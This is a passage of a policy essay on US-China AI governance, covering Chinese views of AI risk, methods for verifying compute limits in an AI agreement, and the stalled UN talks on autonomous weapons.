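The other sceptical explanation is that Beijing wants chips. Export controls come up repeatedly in its texts on AI governance. A Xinhua survey in July 2026 accused a few developed countries of building technological barriers to protect their monopoly. The Fudan researchers called the chip question the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in talks on AI. Chen, the Shandong columnist, listed access to technology and relief from export controls among the issues that China truly cares about. Because these writers are Chinese, this part of the sceptical case doesn't depend on Western suspicion. It also fits the USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), in which the commission, which advises Congress, describes China as seeking self-sufficiency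 against what it sees as containment.

But wanting chips does not show that China's concern about safety is false. A government can fear an accident and also want the best hardware, as the American government does. Chinese officials also warn about loss of control at home, which is some evidence that the concern is real. On 1 September Wang Lihong, an official at China's internet regulator, told a domestic press conference that more capable models were bringing "extreme" risks of loss of control. She also listed "technological hegemony" among the five main dangers, according to 钛媒体's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). The regulator's 2025 safety guidance for companies had already included loss of control. *Qiushi*, a Chinese-language theory journal, is written mainly for party officials, so it would be an odd place to lobby Washington about chips.

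Leading Chinese scientists share the worry. According to 观察者网's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, told a forum there in July that the risk of AI replacing humans and driving them to extinction had always existed, and that people must not forget their responsibility to control it. In Hong Kong, the philosopher Brian Wong proposed joint risk assessments and coordination against malicious users of AI in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (2026). Neither speaks for the government, though Zeng would have found it harder to express his views at an official forum if the leadership objected to them.

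Both sides of the Chinese record also appeared in The Straits Times in September. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers Anthropic described. A day later, the column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argued that Beijing was more immediately afraid of people using AI to tear society apart. Both can be right, since a security minister and an internet regulator have different jobs and naturally fear different things.

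China's concern about AI's dangers looks sincere but not dominant. Chinese officials have warned about AI at home, in Chinese, where the warnings bring them little diplomatic benefit, but they have not yet given anything up to act on the concern. Beijing dismissed American calls to slow down in the same days that its security minister was listing AI's dangers, as Rao (2026) pointed out in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. If China offered to report serious accidents with its own models under a binding agreement, without asking for chips in return, that would be stronger evidence that it treats these dangers as a priority. Its 2009 agreement with Russia on missile launches is a precedent, and reporting accidents would not lock China into second place behind the United States.

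## Could each side check compliance without exposing its secrets?

The United States and China could already check some limits on AI, for example by sending inspectors to count the chips in large data centres. They could not yet check what those chips are computing without revealing information that each government wants to keep from the other. Engineers are designing tools that would reveal less, but most are not ready, and AI developers keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips.

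Much of the resistance in both capitals comes from two concerns about verification, both of which could be justified. The best American argument against a treaty is that China could secretly break it, and a common Chinese worry is that inspectors would come to spy.

### The transparency-security trade-off

An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a country is complying with an agreement may also learn how to defeat that country in a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, called this the transparency-security trade-off and argued that it is the main obstacle to limits on weapons.

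Coe and Vaynman asked why governments so often refuse to let rivals inspect them. Both sides in an arms race would be better off if they agreed on the likely outcome and saved the money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each expects the other to cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman thought this was incomplete, because a country that is not cheating can prove it by allowing inspections.

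In the model, country B could secretly build a new weapon. Country A wants to prevent that, and can respond with sanctions, war or weapons of its own. A deal would give B something in return for not arming. B can stay closed, leaving A to rely on spies and satellites, or it can admit inspectors, which gives A a better chance of detecting a secret weapons program.

A deal has to pass two tests. The first is that B must not expect to gain by cheating:

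δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right side is B's incentive to arm. λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one round of bargaining, W is what B could get once it had the weapon, V is what it would get if the deal collapsed, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is what B risks losing by trying. S is the most that A can offer B for complying. B loses it if the attempt succeeds, because A then notices the new weapon, or if the attempt fails and A detects it, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ, which is below one, gives future gains less weight than present ones.

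More access (a higher τ) makes the first test easier to pass. But it also shows A's inspectors where B is weak, which improves A's prospects in a fight. The second test is that A must still prefer the deal to exploiting that knowledge. Otherwise B will not risk granting access. The first test sets a minimum level of access and the second sets a maximum, so a deal is possible only if the minimum does not exceed the maximum.

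In Coe and Vaynman's model, mistrust alone would not prevent an agreement. If inspectors learned only whether B was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, because B could allow enough inspection to make cheating hopeless. In an online appendix, they show that their main results still hold when both countries can arm, as the United States and China can.

### An illustration with invented numbers

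A simpler version of the problem, with made-up numbers, shows how the two tests interact. It treats exposure simply as a harm to the country that allows inspection.

Suppose a country gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if its rival catches it, which happens with probability p. The country complies if it does not expect to gain from cheating, that is, if (1 − p)G ≤ pL, or p ≥ G/(G + L). With G = 60 and L = 40, p must be at least 0.6.

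Let T be the access that inspectors get, from 0 (none) to 1 (everything), and suppose at first that p = T. The inspectors then need T to be at least 0.6. But access also exposes secrets. If this exposure harms the country by 50T and the deal benefits it by 25, the country will accept a T of at most 0.5. The inspectors need more access than the country will accept, so there is no deal.

| Case | Detection needed | Access needed | Most access the country will give | Deal? |
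|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: G = 60, p = T | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | No |
| Better tools: p = 1.5T | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Better tools, but G = 160 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.5 | No |
| The same, but exposure costs only 40T | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.625 | Yes |

In the second row, better tools make a deal possible again, since any T from 0.4 to 0.5 now works. In the third row, a larger gain from cheating makes it impossible again. This is the main worry about AI. If leaders believe that a secret lead of a few months could decide the competition, they will demand more certainty than the same tools can provide. The last row shows a different kind of progress, in which inspectors see as much as before but reveal fewer secrets. Most technical work on verifying AI is meant to achieve this.

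The example also suggests that negotiators can lower G by choosing what to limit. Coe and Vaynman observed that a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because a few hidden weapons matter less when each side already has a hundred.

### Iraq, battleships and satellites

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three groups of cases, of which Iraq is the most disturbing. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Almost all the blocked visits involved Saddam Hussein's palaces or the office that both hid the weapons programmes and ran his personal security. He had reason to worry, since the United States was encouraging coups against him and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. In recordings of his meetings captured after the invasion, his officials discuss whether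 the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

Senior American officials took his refusals as proof that he was hiding weapons. They could make the same mistake about AI. A Chinese laboratory might turn inspectors away to protect its censorship methods or an unrelated army project, and Washington would probably conclude that it was cheating.

The second group comes from the years between the world wars, when the great powers limited their large warships but failed to limit their armies and air forces. Countries could detect a new battleship without inspectors because it took years to build in an open yard. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers. Inspections would probably have worked, as the Allies had shown in defeated Germany, but Britain resisted them to hide its weakness, which can be as strong a reason for secrecy as hiding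 an advantage. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that its stocks of some war materials were dangerously low and that this was tolerable only while other countries did not know.

During the Cold War, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, partly because better satellites had made inspectors unnecessary. Satellites were not enough to verify the INF Treaty, because the missiles were mobile, so the Americans devised a sensor for one factory's exit that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that their generals' secrecy was hiding waste and incompetence more than military strength.

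According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the theory hard to dismiss, but they chose the cases, and some failed negotiations faced obstacles other than the trade-off. China's main objection to nuclear reductions, for example, is that a freeze would leave it permanently inferior, even with perfect inspections. The theory seems most reliable for predicting which limits governments will accept once they want an agreement.

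### Civilian and military AI look alike

Most weapons have civilian counterparts, and how much this complicates inspection depends on two things. The first is whether an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one. The second is how widely both armies and companies use the technology, because inspecting something used everywhere will also reveal much beyond what the inspector came to check.

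Nuclear technology has only the first problem. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside to check. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and from most of the armed forces, so even a thorough inspection reveals little about tanks or submarines. Governments have therefore accepted fairly intrusive nuclear inspections. Warships have only the second problem, so spies were enough to check compliance.

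A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and in the late 1970s Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. By then, satellites also served ordinary military operations and many businesses. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, and that the inspections needed to try might expose too much sensitive information. Several rounds of talks on such weapons failed.

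AI looks worse than space on both counts. The model that helps a bank write software can also help an army find weaknesses in enemy networks, and nothing about the data centre would show which it was doing. Both countries are also putting AI into almost everything. If this reasoning is right, governments would do better to regulate how armies use AI than what AI they own, although they would then learn of a violation only after the damage was done.

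The argument is very strong against a limit on military AI alone. It is weaker against a limit on all large training runs, because inspectors would not have to determine what a model was for. Coe and Vaynman noted that the powers of the 1920s could in theory have banned both military and civilian vehicles to avoid having to tell them apart, at an enormous cost to their economies. A limit on training would cost much less than a ban on lorries. But it would stop some useful civilian models along with the dangerous ones, and inspectors would still have to distinguish data centres used to train models from those used to run them for customers.

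### What an outsider can see

Hardware is the visible part of AI. Few factories can make the most advanced chips, and satellites can photograph large data centres and the power lines and cooling equipment they need. The sites are also becoming more conspicuous. Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

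However, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of global AI computing in 2025. Inspectors who watched only those companies would miss most of the hardware that someone could use to break an agreement.

Algorithms are very hard to detect, because an engineer can carry an important improvement in their head and a rival may not learn of it for months. A model's weights are a computer file, which thieves can copy while leaving the original in place. It is also hard to tell from outside what a computation is for, since a photograph can show that a data centre is running but not what it is being used for.

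Released models are a partial exception. Chinese companies let anyone download the weights of many of their best models, so American officials can test those without asking. But developers do not release everything. In December 2026 Anthropic published charts that included three internal models from August, September and November. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 pointed out in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model was well ahead of the best model Anthropic had released. Testing public models therefore shows what a company could build some months ago.

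### Ways to check a data centre

Two reports set out most of the available methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how a government could locate a rival's AI chips, confirm that known chips were not being used for a large training run, and make sure that a model it tested was the real one. Scher and Thiergart wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the RAND research institute, describes six layers of verification for computing that uses thousands of advanced chips over several months.

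The six layers are security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Baker and colleagues argued that each layer, if fully developed, could verify an agreement largely on its own, so a country that defeated one would still face the other five. The table combines their layers with several methods from Scher and Thiergart.

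| Method | What the inspected country must allow | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and intelligence work | Nothing | In use, but results are uncertain |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Safe contact with its employees | Could start soon, but effectiveness is unclear |
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Foreign inspectors in its data centres | Could start at once |
| Chips that report their own location | New or modified chips | Needs chips that resist tampering |
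| Slow connections between groups of chips | Visits and changes to equipment, but no access to code | Probably needs only small changes to existing technology |
| Power meters and other sensors | Sensors on site and checks on samples of its work | Needs research |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Jointly approved equipment in its data centres | Needs design and testing |
| Security features inside chips | Confidential records of what its chips do | Needs research and perhaps new chips |

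Scher and Thiergart preferred tracking chips from the factory onwards to searching for secret data centres. Developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so a country might cheat without building anything large enough to attract attention. Tracking depends on a reliable count of existing chips, which smuggling has made harder to get.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can audit how the operator uses each one. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The operator declares how it used those hours, and inspectors repeat a sample of the declared work on separate computers to see whether they get the same results. If the checks account for 95 percent of the hours, the remaining 5 percent equals 500 chips running all month, and the inspectors can judge whether that is enough to break the agreement.

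The operator does not want to hand its code and weights to foreign inspectors, so the work has to be repeated on a computer that both governments trust and that reports only whether the results match. Coe and Vaynman had suggested a similar way around the trade-off, in which a neutral third party could look at everything and reveal only whether a country was complying, provided that neither side could bribe or infiltrate it. Most proposals for verifying AI involve trying to build a machine that does this job.

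Each side may distrust verification equipment made by the other. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and Chinese researchers already suspect tampering when the United States tests chips bound for China. Americans would be just as wary of a device built around a Chinese chip. The two countries would probably have to design the equipment together, let each side take samples apart, and choose at random which units go into use. This would be slow, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on missile sensors in a similar way in the 1980s.

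In a related proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), companies would log all their computing and publish the share used to make models more capable. In one hypothetical example, that share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent under an agreed slowdown. Dean and Larsen concluded that a basic audit would not be robust enough if companies had strong reasons to evade it, but that extra measures could reduce the error to about 6 percent. At a company with several hundred thousand chips, that error could still hide a large project.

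### How soon could the methods work?

Scher and Thiergart estimated that the great majority of their methods needed years of research, and they assumed strong political support for an agreement, which does not exist now. They were still fairly optimistic, because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. It can, but the less the tools can do, the more an inspector has to see in person, which increases the risk to the host's secrets.

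Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, reached a similar conclusion. They outlined a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expected that a determined government could get around the chip-based and sensor-based layers until researchers made substantial progress. Much of the equipment they described did not exist yet, so their optimism is about what engineers could build.

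Methods that rely on people are the most ready to use, but they would probably work better in the United States than in China, where secrecy laws would deter whistleblowers. Coe and Vaynman found the same imbalance in the Cold War, when Washington wanted inspections and Moscow resisted them because American society was more open.

David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argued in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, that a treaty would not have to wait for better verification technology. If the two countries agreed to stop training today, they could switch off the data centres and check compliance with inspectors and satellites. Better tools would make an agreement much cheaper by letting them switch the data centres back on for permitted work. That seems right, but an agreement that required closing most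 of the AI industry would have almost no chance in either country, so in practice whether the countries reach any agreement may well depend on the tools.

Interest in building verification tools is growing. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, an article that promotes such tools. On 24 November, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a group of Chinese and Western researchers published a joint study, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It describes approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and says that they vary in maturity and need further testing. The study binds neither government, but researchers from both countries have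 at least agreed on a description of the task.

Some companies also share information voluntarily. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* how it divides its computing, and said it planned to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. This shows that a developer can reveal a great deal to outsiders it chooses. But a Chinese official could reasonably distrust evaluators picked by an American company, and Anthropic would be very unlikely to give the same access to evaluators picked by Beijing.

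### Is there an equivalent of naval tonnage?

A week before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* urged American officials to talk to China about AI but sign nothing. It warned that Japan had walked out of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and built freely, after its partners had spent years planning their fleets around the limits, and that the Soviet Union had stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly violated it. AI carries both dangers, the paper argued, because "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain" (a model's parameter count is a poor guide to its abilities) and because a research programme that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it.

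The naval example fits R Street's argument badly. R Street blamed both failures on the difficulty of verification, but Japan left the naval treaty openly. It gave notice in December 1934, as the treaty allowed, and the limits stayed in force until the end of 1936. The United States was also weaker than the treaty allowed, because it had not built all the ships it was permitted, and Congress did not authorise a fleet of full treaty size until 1934. The treaty failed because Japan no longer accepted a smaller fleet than the American and British ones. Better inspections would not have helped with that, though it is a warning for an AI agreement that leaves one country behind.

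Tonnage was a less exact measure than R Street implied. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000. Spies could count the ships and see the size of their guns, but they could not weigh them, and some Japanese cruisers turned out to weigh much more than declared. The British Admiralty accepted that it would miss small violations because it expected to notice large ones. A measure for AI would likewise need to expose large violations but could miss small ones.

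The main proposals would limit computing power rather than the number of parameters, which R Street rightly says would be a poor measure. Computing power is easier to check because chips are physical objects, few factories make the best ones, and large numbers of them need a great deal of electricity. Chips are quite like battleships in that respect, though much easier to move. An inspector who missed a few hundred chips would often be in the same position as the Admiralty with its overweight ships.

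The stronger version of the objection is that computing power measures the wrong thing. Each year, AI developers learn to get roughly six times as much out of the same computing power, so the number of chips inspectors should look for keeps falling. Tonnage was a steadier measure for battleships, since a 35,000-ton ship of 1934 was not six times as powerful as one of 1933.

The naval treaties also show that countries may compete in whatever a limit leaves out. The Washington treaty did not restrict the number of cruisers, so the navies competed in cruisers until another treaty limited those in 1930. A limit on one stage of AI development would probably push effort into the others. A limit that nobody could update would soon be worth very little, but R Street's conclusion that governments should never sign a limit does not follow from this.

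### Capable models with less computing

Developers measure training in operations, the arithmetic steps that the chips perform. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. That threshold was a guess at the minimum amount of computation needed to train the most dangerous models.

Three years later that guess looks too high. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities. 机器之心 reported a similar statement from another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, who added that many of the models had used far fewer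 operations.

The news alarmed people who had hoped to regulate AI by controlling computing power. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, called it "really bad news" for most proposed agreements, because unmonitored groups of chips might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Another contributor replied that Anthropic was describing most of its models, so the strongest could still have used more. The reply is fair but only partly reassuring, because a model trained with less computing power may be able to do next year what only the strongest can do this year.

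*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which puts the results of many tests on a single scale, estimates that better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by roughly a factor of six each year. We can roughly calculate how this would affect an agreement by assuming a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and a training run that lasts 100 days.

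| Time | Operations needed for the same ability | Chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the agreement | 10^26 | about 29,000 |
| One year later | 1.7 × 10^25 | about 4,800 |
| Two years later | 2.8 × 10^24 | about 800 |

Inspectors could easily find 29,000 chips in one place, but 800 would fit in a corner of an ordinary data centre. That is fewer than the thousands of chips for which Baker and colleagues designed their six layers. To keep the same abilities out of reach, the two governments would have to lower the limit every year and inspect many more sites, including those of companies and universities that have nothing to do with frontier AI. In terms of the earlier illustration, the access needed would keep rising while the host's willingness to grant it stayed the same.

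Hardware creates pressure in the opposite direction. As chips improve and companies buy more of them, more models pass any fixed threshold. Epoch AI has warned that regulators will have to either cover many models or keep raising the threshold. Raising it makes sense if the aim is to single out the few largest projects, but it has to fall if the aim is to keep anyone from gaining a dangerous ability. Negotiators would have to choose between these aims, and their choice would greatly affect how many data centres each side had to open to inspection.

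The table probably exaggerates how fast a limit would decay, because it assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate under an agreement. Researchers find improvements by running experiments, which need chips. Kaplan himself described computing as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A strict limit would therefore slow the progress that undermines it, though nobody knows by how much. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who drafted a complete agreement led by the United States and China, proposed restricting dangerous research as well as the scale of training. That would address the cause of the decay, but inspectors would find research much harder to police than chips.

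Another option is to limit what a model can do, regardless of what it took to build. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A lower loss generally means a more capable model, so developers would agree not to go below a set loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. They could not get around the limit by using a better algorithm, because that would lower the loss too.

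Kaplan pointed out that pretraining loss also has a gap, because it doesn't account for the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A company could stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable, much as the navies of the 1920s built cruisers when battleships were limited. Verification between two governments would add another difficulty. Inspectors can count chips with a camera, but checking a model's loss requires running the model, and a country could present a weaker one. The two sides would again need secure computers that they both trust.

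Still, the episode showed that some secrets are less valuable than their owners suppose. Developers had long guarded their loss figures, but then OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs within two weeks of each other. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* had argued in August that leading companies in both countries probably already understood most general technical measures of this kind, so sharing them was unlikely to alter the balance between the United States and China. Soviet leaders likewise discovered that secrecy about their missile factories was less valuable than they had supposed. If the two governments reviewed each of their AI secrets to see whether it would help the other side, they might find that they could allow more access than either offers now.

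Washington and Beijing would also have to work quickly. An agreement based on computing power or test results would need revision at least once a year, but the two governments took more than a year to agree on one sentence about nuclear weapons.

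## Why have rules on military AI stayed non-binding?

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for thirteen years without agreeing on a binding rule. The most obvious reason is that the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces want these weapons and expect to need them against one another. But Washington and Beijing have also turned down non-binding texts on military AI, so they object to more than treaties. Governments also disagree about what human control of a weapon means, and nobody has a good way to verify that control.

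### What a limit would touch

| Use | What the AI does | Why a limit is sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Sorts intelligence, predicts enemy moves, drafts plans | Checks could show a rival how commanders think and what their spies know |
| Targeting | Proposes targets for people to approve | Checks could expose target lists and what sensors can see |
| Autonomous weapons | Select and attack targets without further human intervention | An army could lose battles in which the enemy jams its radio links |
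| Nuclear command | Helps to detect an attack or pass on orders | Checks could expose the warning systems and procedures that deterrence depends on |

These uses overlap. The same image-recognition program can point out a tank to an analyst, recommend a strike on it, or steer a drone into it. The UN talks deal only with autonomous weapons, so even if they succeeded completely, an army could still let software choose its targets as long as a person approved them.

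Among military uses of AI, governments come closest to agreeing on nuclear command, as the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi showed. Since 2022, American policy has been to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Even so, the United States and Russia voted in late 2025 against a General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. A government can promise that a person will make the decision and still refuse to discuss the software used to warn that person of an attack.

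### Thirteen years in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has 128 parties, including the United States, China and Russia. It restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

The United States and China have agreed to ban a new weapon before. In 1995 they adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently, although a Chinese company was then marketing such a device and the Pentagon had been developing laser weapons that could damage eyes. China joined the protocol, which has no inspectors, in 1998, and the United States joined in 2009. Autonomous weapons are much harder to give up than blinding lasers, which both armies could give up fairly easily because they had many other ways to disable an enemy soldier and could still use lasers to measure distances and guide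 bombs.

Informal talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014. In 2018 China said it wanted to ban the use, but not the development, of fully autonomous weapons. In 2019 all the parties, including the United States and China, accepted eleven non-binding principles. From 2023 the expert group's task was to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). That wording let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same text.

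The experts finished in early September 2026, when nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes a planning meeting held the next week. The American delegate praised the definition and asked for several more years of expert work on how existing law applies, along with voluntary exchanges about national practice. The Russian delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. China's delegate spoke briefly and hoped for a "mutually acceptable mandate". Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced major changes at the last minute.

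The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. A former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency told Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that Russia blocked the opening session over the European Union's right to speak and that delegates worked informally all week. A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened on the last night, when the protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". In the text at about two in the morning, governments were still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

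The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft this instrument, and governments will decide afterwards whether to make it binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Switzerland, which presided, called the result a significant step forward, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it.

Løvold, who favours a treaty, blamed both Russia and the United States, but he attributes the final two changes to Russia alone. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weaker outcome to Russian opposition. The United States had argued for voluntary norms, so it got much of what it wanted without having to cast the last veto. It is unclear whether the American delegation would have blocked a treaty by itself.

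China does not appear in Løvold's account of that night, and its position makes it easy to stay in the background. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) supports negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", and says that countries should first agree on working definitions and on what the rules would cover. The September text partly meets the first condition. If China still considers conditions immature in 2028, its stated support for a treaty will be hard to take seriously.

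Most governments support international action on autonomous weapons. In November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as supporters of a binding instrument in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though Jurist described them more cautiously as supporting one or being open to negotiating one. In the General Assembly's disarmament committee, where no country has a veto, 164 states, including the United States, voted in 2023 for a resolution urging action on autonomous weapons, while China abstained. In November 2025, 156 states backed a call to complete the elements of an instrument. China abstained again, but the United States voted against, alongside Russia, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). The 2026 resolution won 163 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on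 autonomous weapons*.

### Declarations and summits

Outside the UN, governments have tried non-binding political commitments on military AI in general. The results show that whether a text is legally binding is only part of the difficulty.

| Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes, as sponsor | No |
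| Blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| Declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 | No | No |

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). China endorsed the first summit's text, a general call for responsible use and more discussion. At the same summit, the United States announced its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Countries that endorse it promise to review new systems for legality, test them, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An early version also called for human control over nuclear weapons decisions, but the version governments endorsed that November left this out.

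China has not given a detailed official reason for staying out of the Political Declaration. In its Global AI Governance Initiative, it opposes "exclusive groups" in AI. In 2021, China's disarmament ambassador said that his country opposed using AI "to seek absolute military superiority", according to SCMP's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. A Chinese official who believes the United States is seeking such superiority has little reason to sign an American list of good practices.

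The Seoul blueprint restored the nuclear commitment in broader wording, which covered all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. China sent a delegation but did not endorse the text. Its foreign ministry said only that China would remain open and constructive. Two months later, Xi agreed with Biden on a bilateral sentence that covered only the decision itself. Xi may have accepted this sentence because it was narrower, since the Seoul wording could apply to early-warning systems. Or he may have preferred to make the promise directly to an American president who was making it too.

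Of the 85 countries that attended the meeting in A Coruña, Spain, 35 signed a list of principles. Neither the United States nor China signed, and neither published a detailed reason. The American refusal fits the Trump administration's general hostility to international AI rules. It also weakens the idea that the United States rejects binding limits because it prefers voluntary ones, although the American delegation in Geneva recommended voluntary norms nine months later.

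### "Unacceptable" weapons and the Pentagon's directive

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposes a legal ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulation of "acceptable" ones. It lists five characteristics of unacceptable weapons, and the ban would cover weapons that have all five. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous but must remain under human control, comply with the laws of war, and allow people to suspend them at any time.

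Suppose an army builds an attack drone that circles over a ten-by-ten-kilometre area chosen by an officer. Its software looks for people carrying rifles and attacks them without human approval. Its programming does not change during the mission, and an operator watching it can order it to abort. The last column shows the same drone without the abort command.

| China's characteristic | Drone with abort command | Drone without it |
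|---|---|---|
| Lethal | Yes | Yes |
| No human intervention or control during the whole task | Arguably | Yes |
| Impossible to stop once started | No | Yes |
| Kills regardless of conditions and targets | No | No |
| Learns and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No | No |
| Meets the test for a ban? | No | No |

The Chinese ban would not cover a machine that hunts people by itself and that nobody can recall. The machine would not be "acceptable" either, because nobody could suspend it, and the paper does not explain what should happen to weapons between the two categories. The fourth characteristic narrows the ban further. The laws of war prohibit weapons that cannot be aimed at a military target, so China is mostly offering to ban weapons that are already illegal.

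The Lieber Institute's article, by Gerald Mako of Cambridge University, called this "a remarkably narrow line" and argued that it leaves room for many systems China is developing. The paper explains the narrowness by saying that general prohibitions could undermine countries' legitimate defence. It also describes its list as incomplete and asks for more specific criteria, so negotiators could tighten the test. But each country would decide how to regulate the acceptable weapons.

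The main American policy is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban any type of autonomous weapon, but most weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. Some are exempt, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

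The officials could approve the example drone under this policy, with or without its abort command, if they were satisfied with the tests and the legal advice. American officials have long said that human judgment does not require a person to control the weapon by hand. An officer can exercise that judgment beforehand by deciding where, when and against what to send the weapon.

The American and Chinese policies permit much the same weapons. The American policy is more detailed and easier to examine, since it names the officials responsible and the Pentagon must tell Congress when it changes the directive. China publishes very little about how it reviews new weapons, but it does say it would accept a treaty banning some weapons. Neither policy gives the other country any assurance, because each government can rewrite its own at any time.

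### Twenty seconds a target

"Human control" is easy to declare because it can mean at least three different things:

- A person approves each attack.
- A person can stop an attack.
- A person has enough time and information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and is free to refuse.

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* reported that Israeli officers in Gaza often spent about twenty seconds reviewing each person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a militant, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military disputed the report and said its analysts examined targets independently. If the report is accurate, the officers' review met the first definition and perhaps the second, but clearly not the third.

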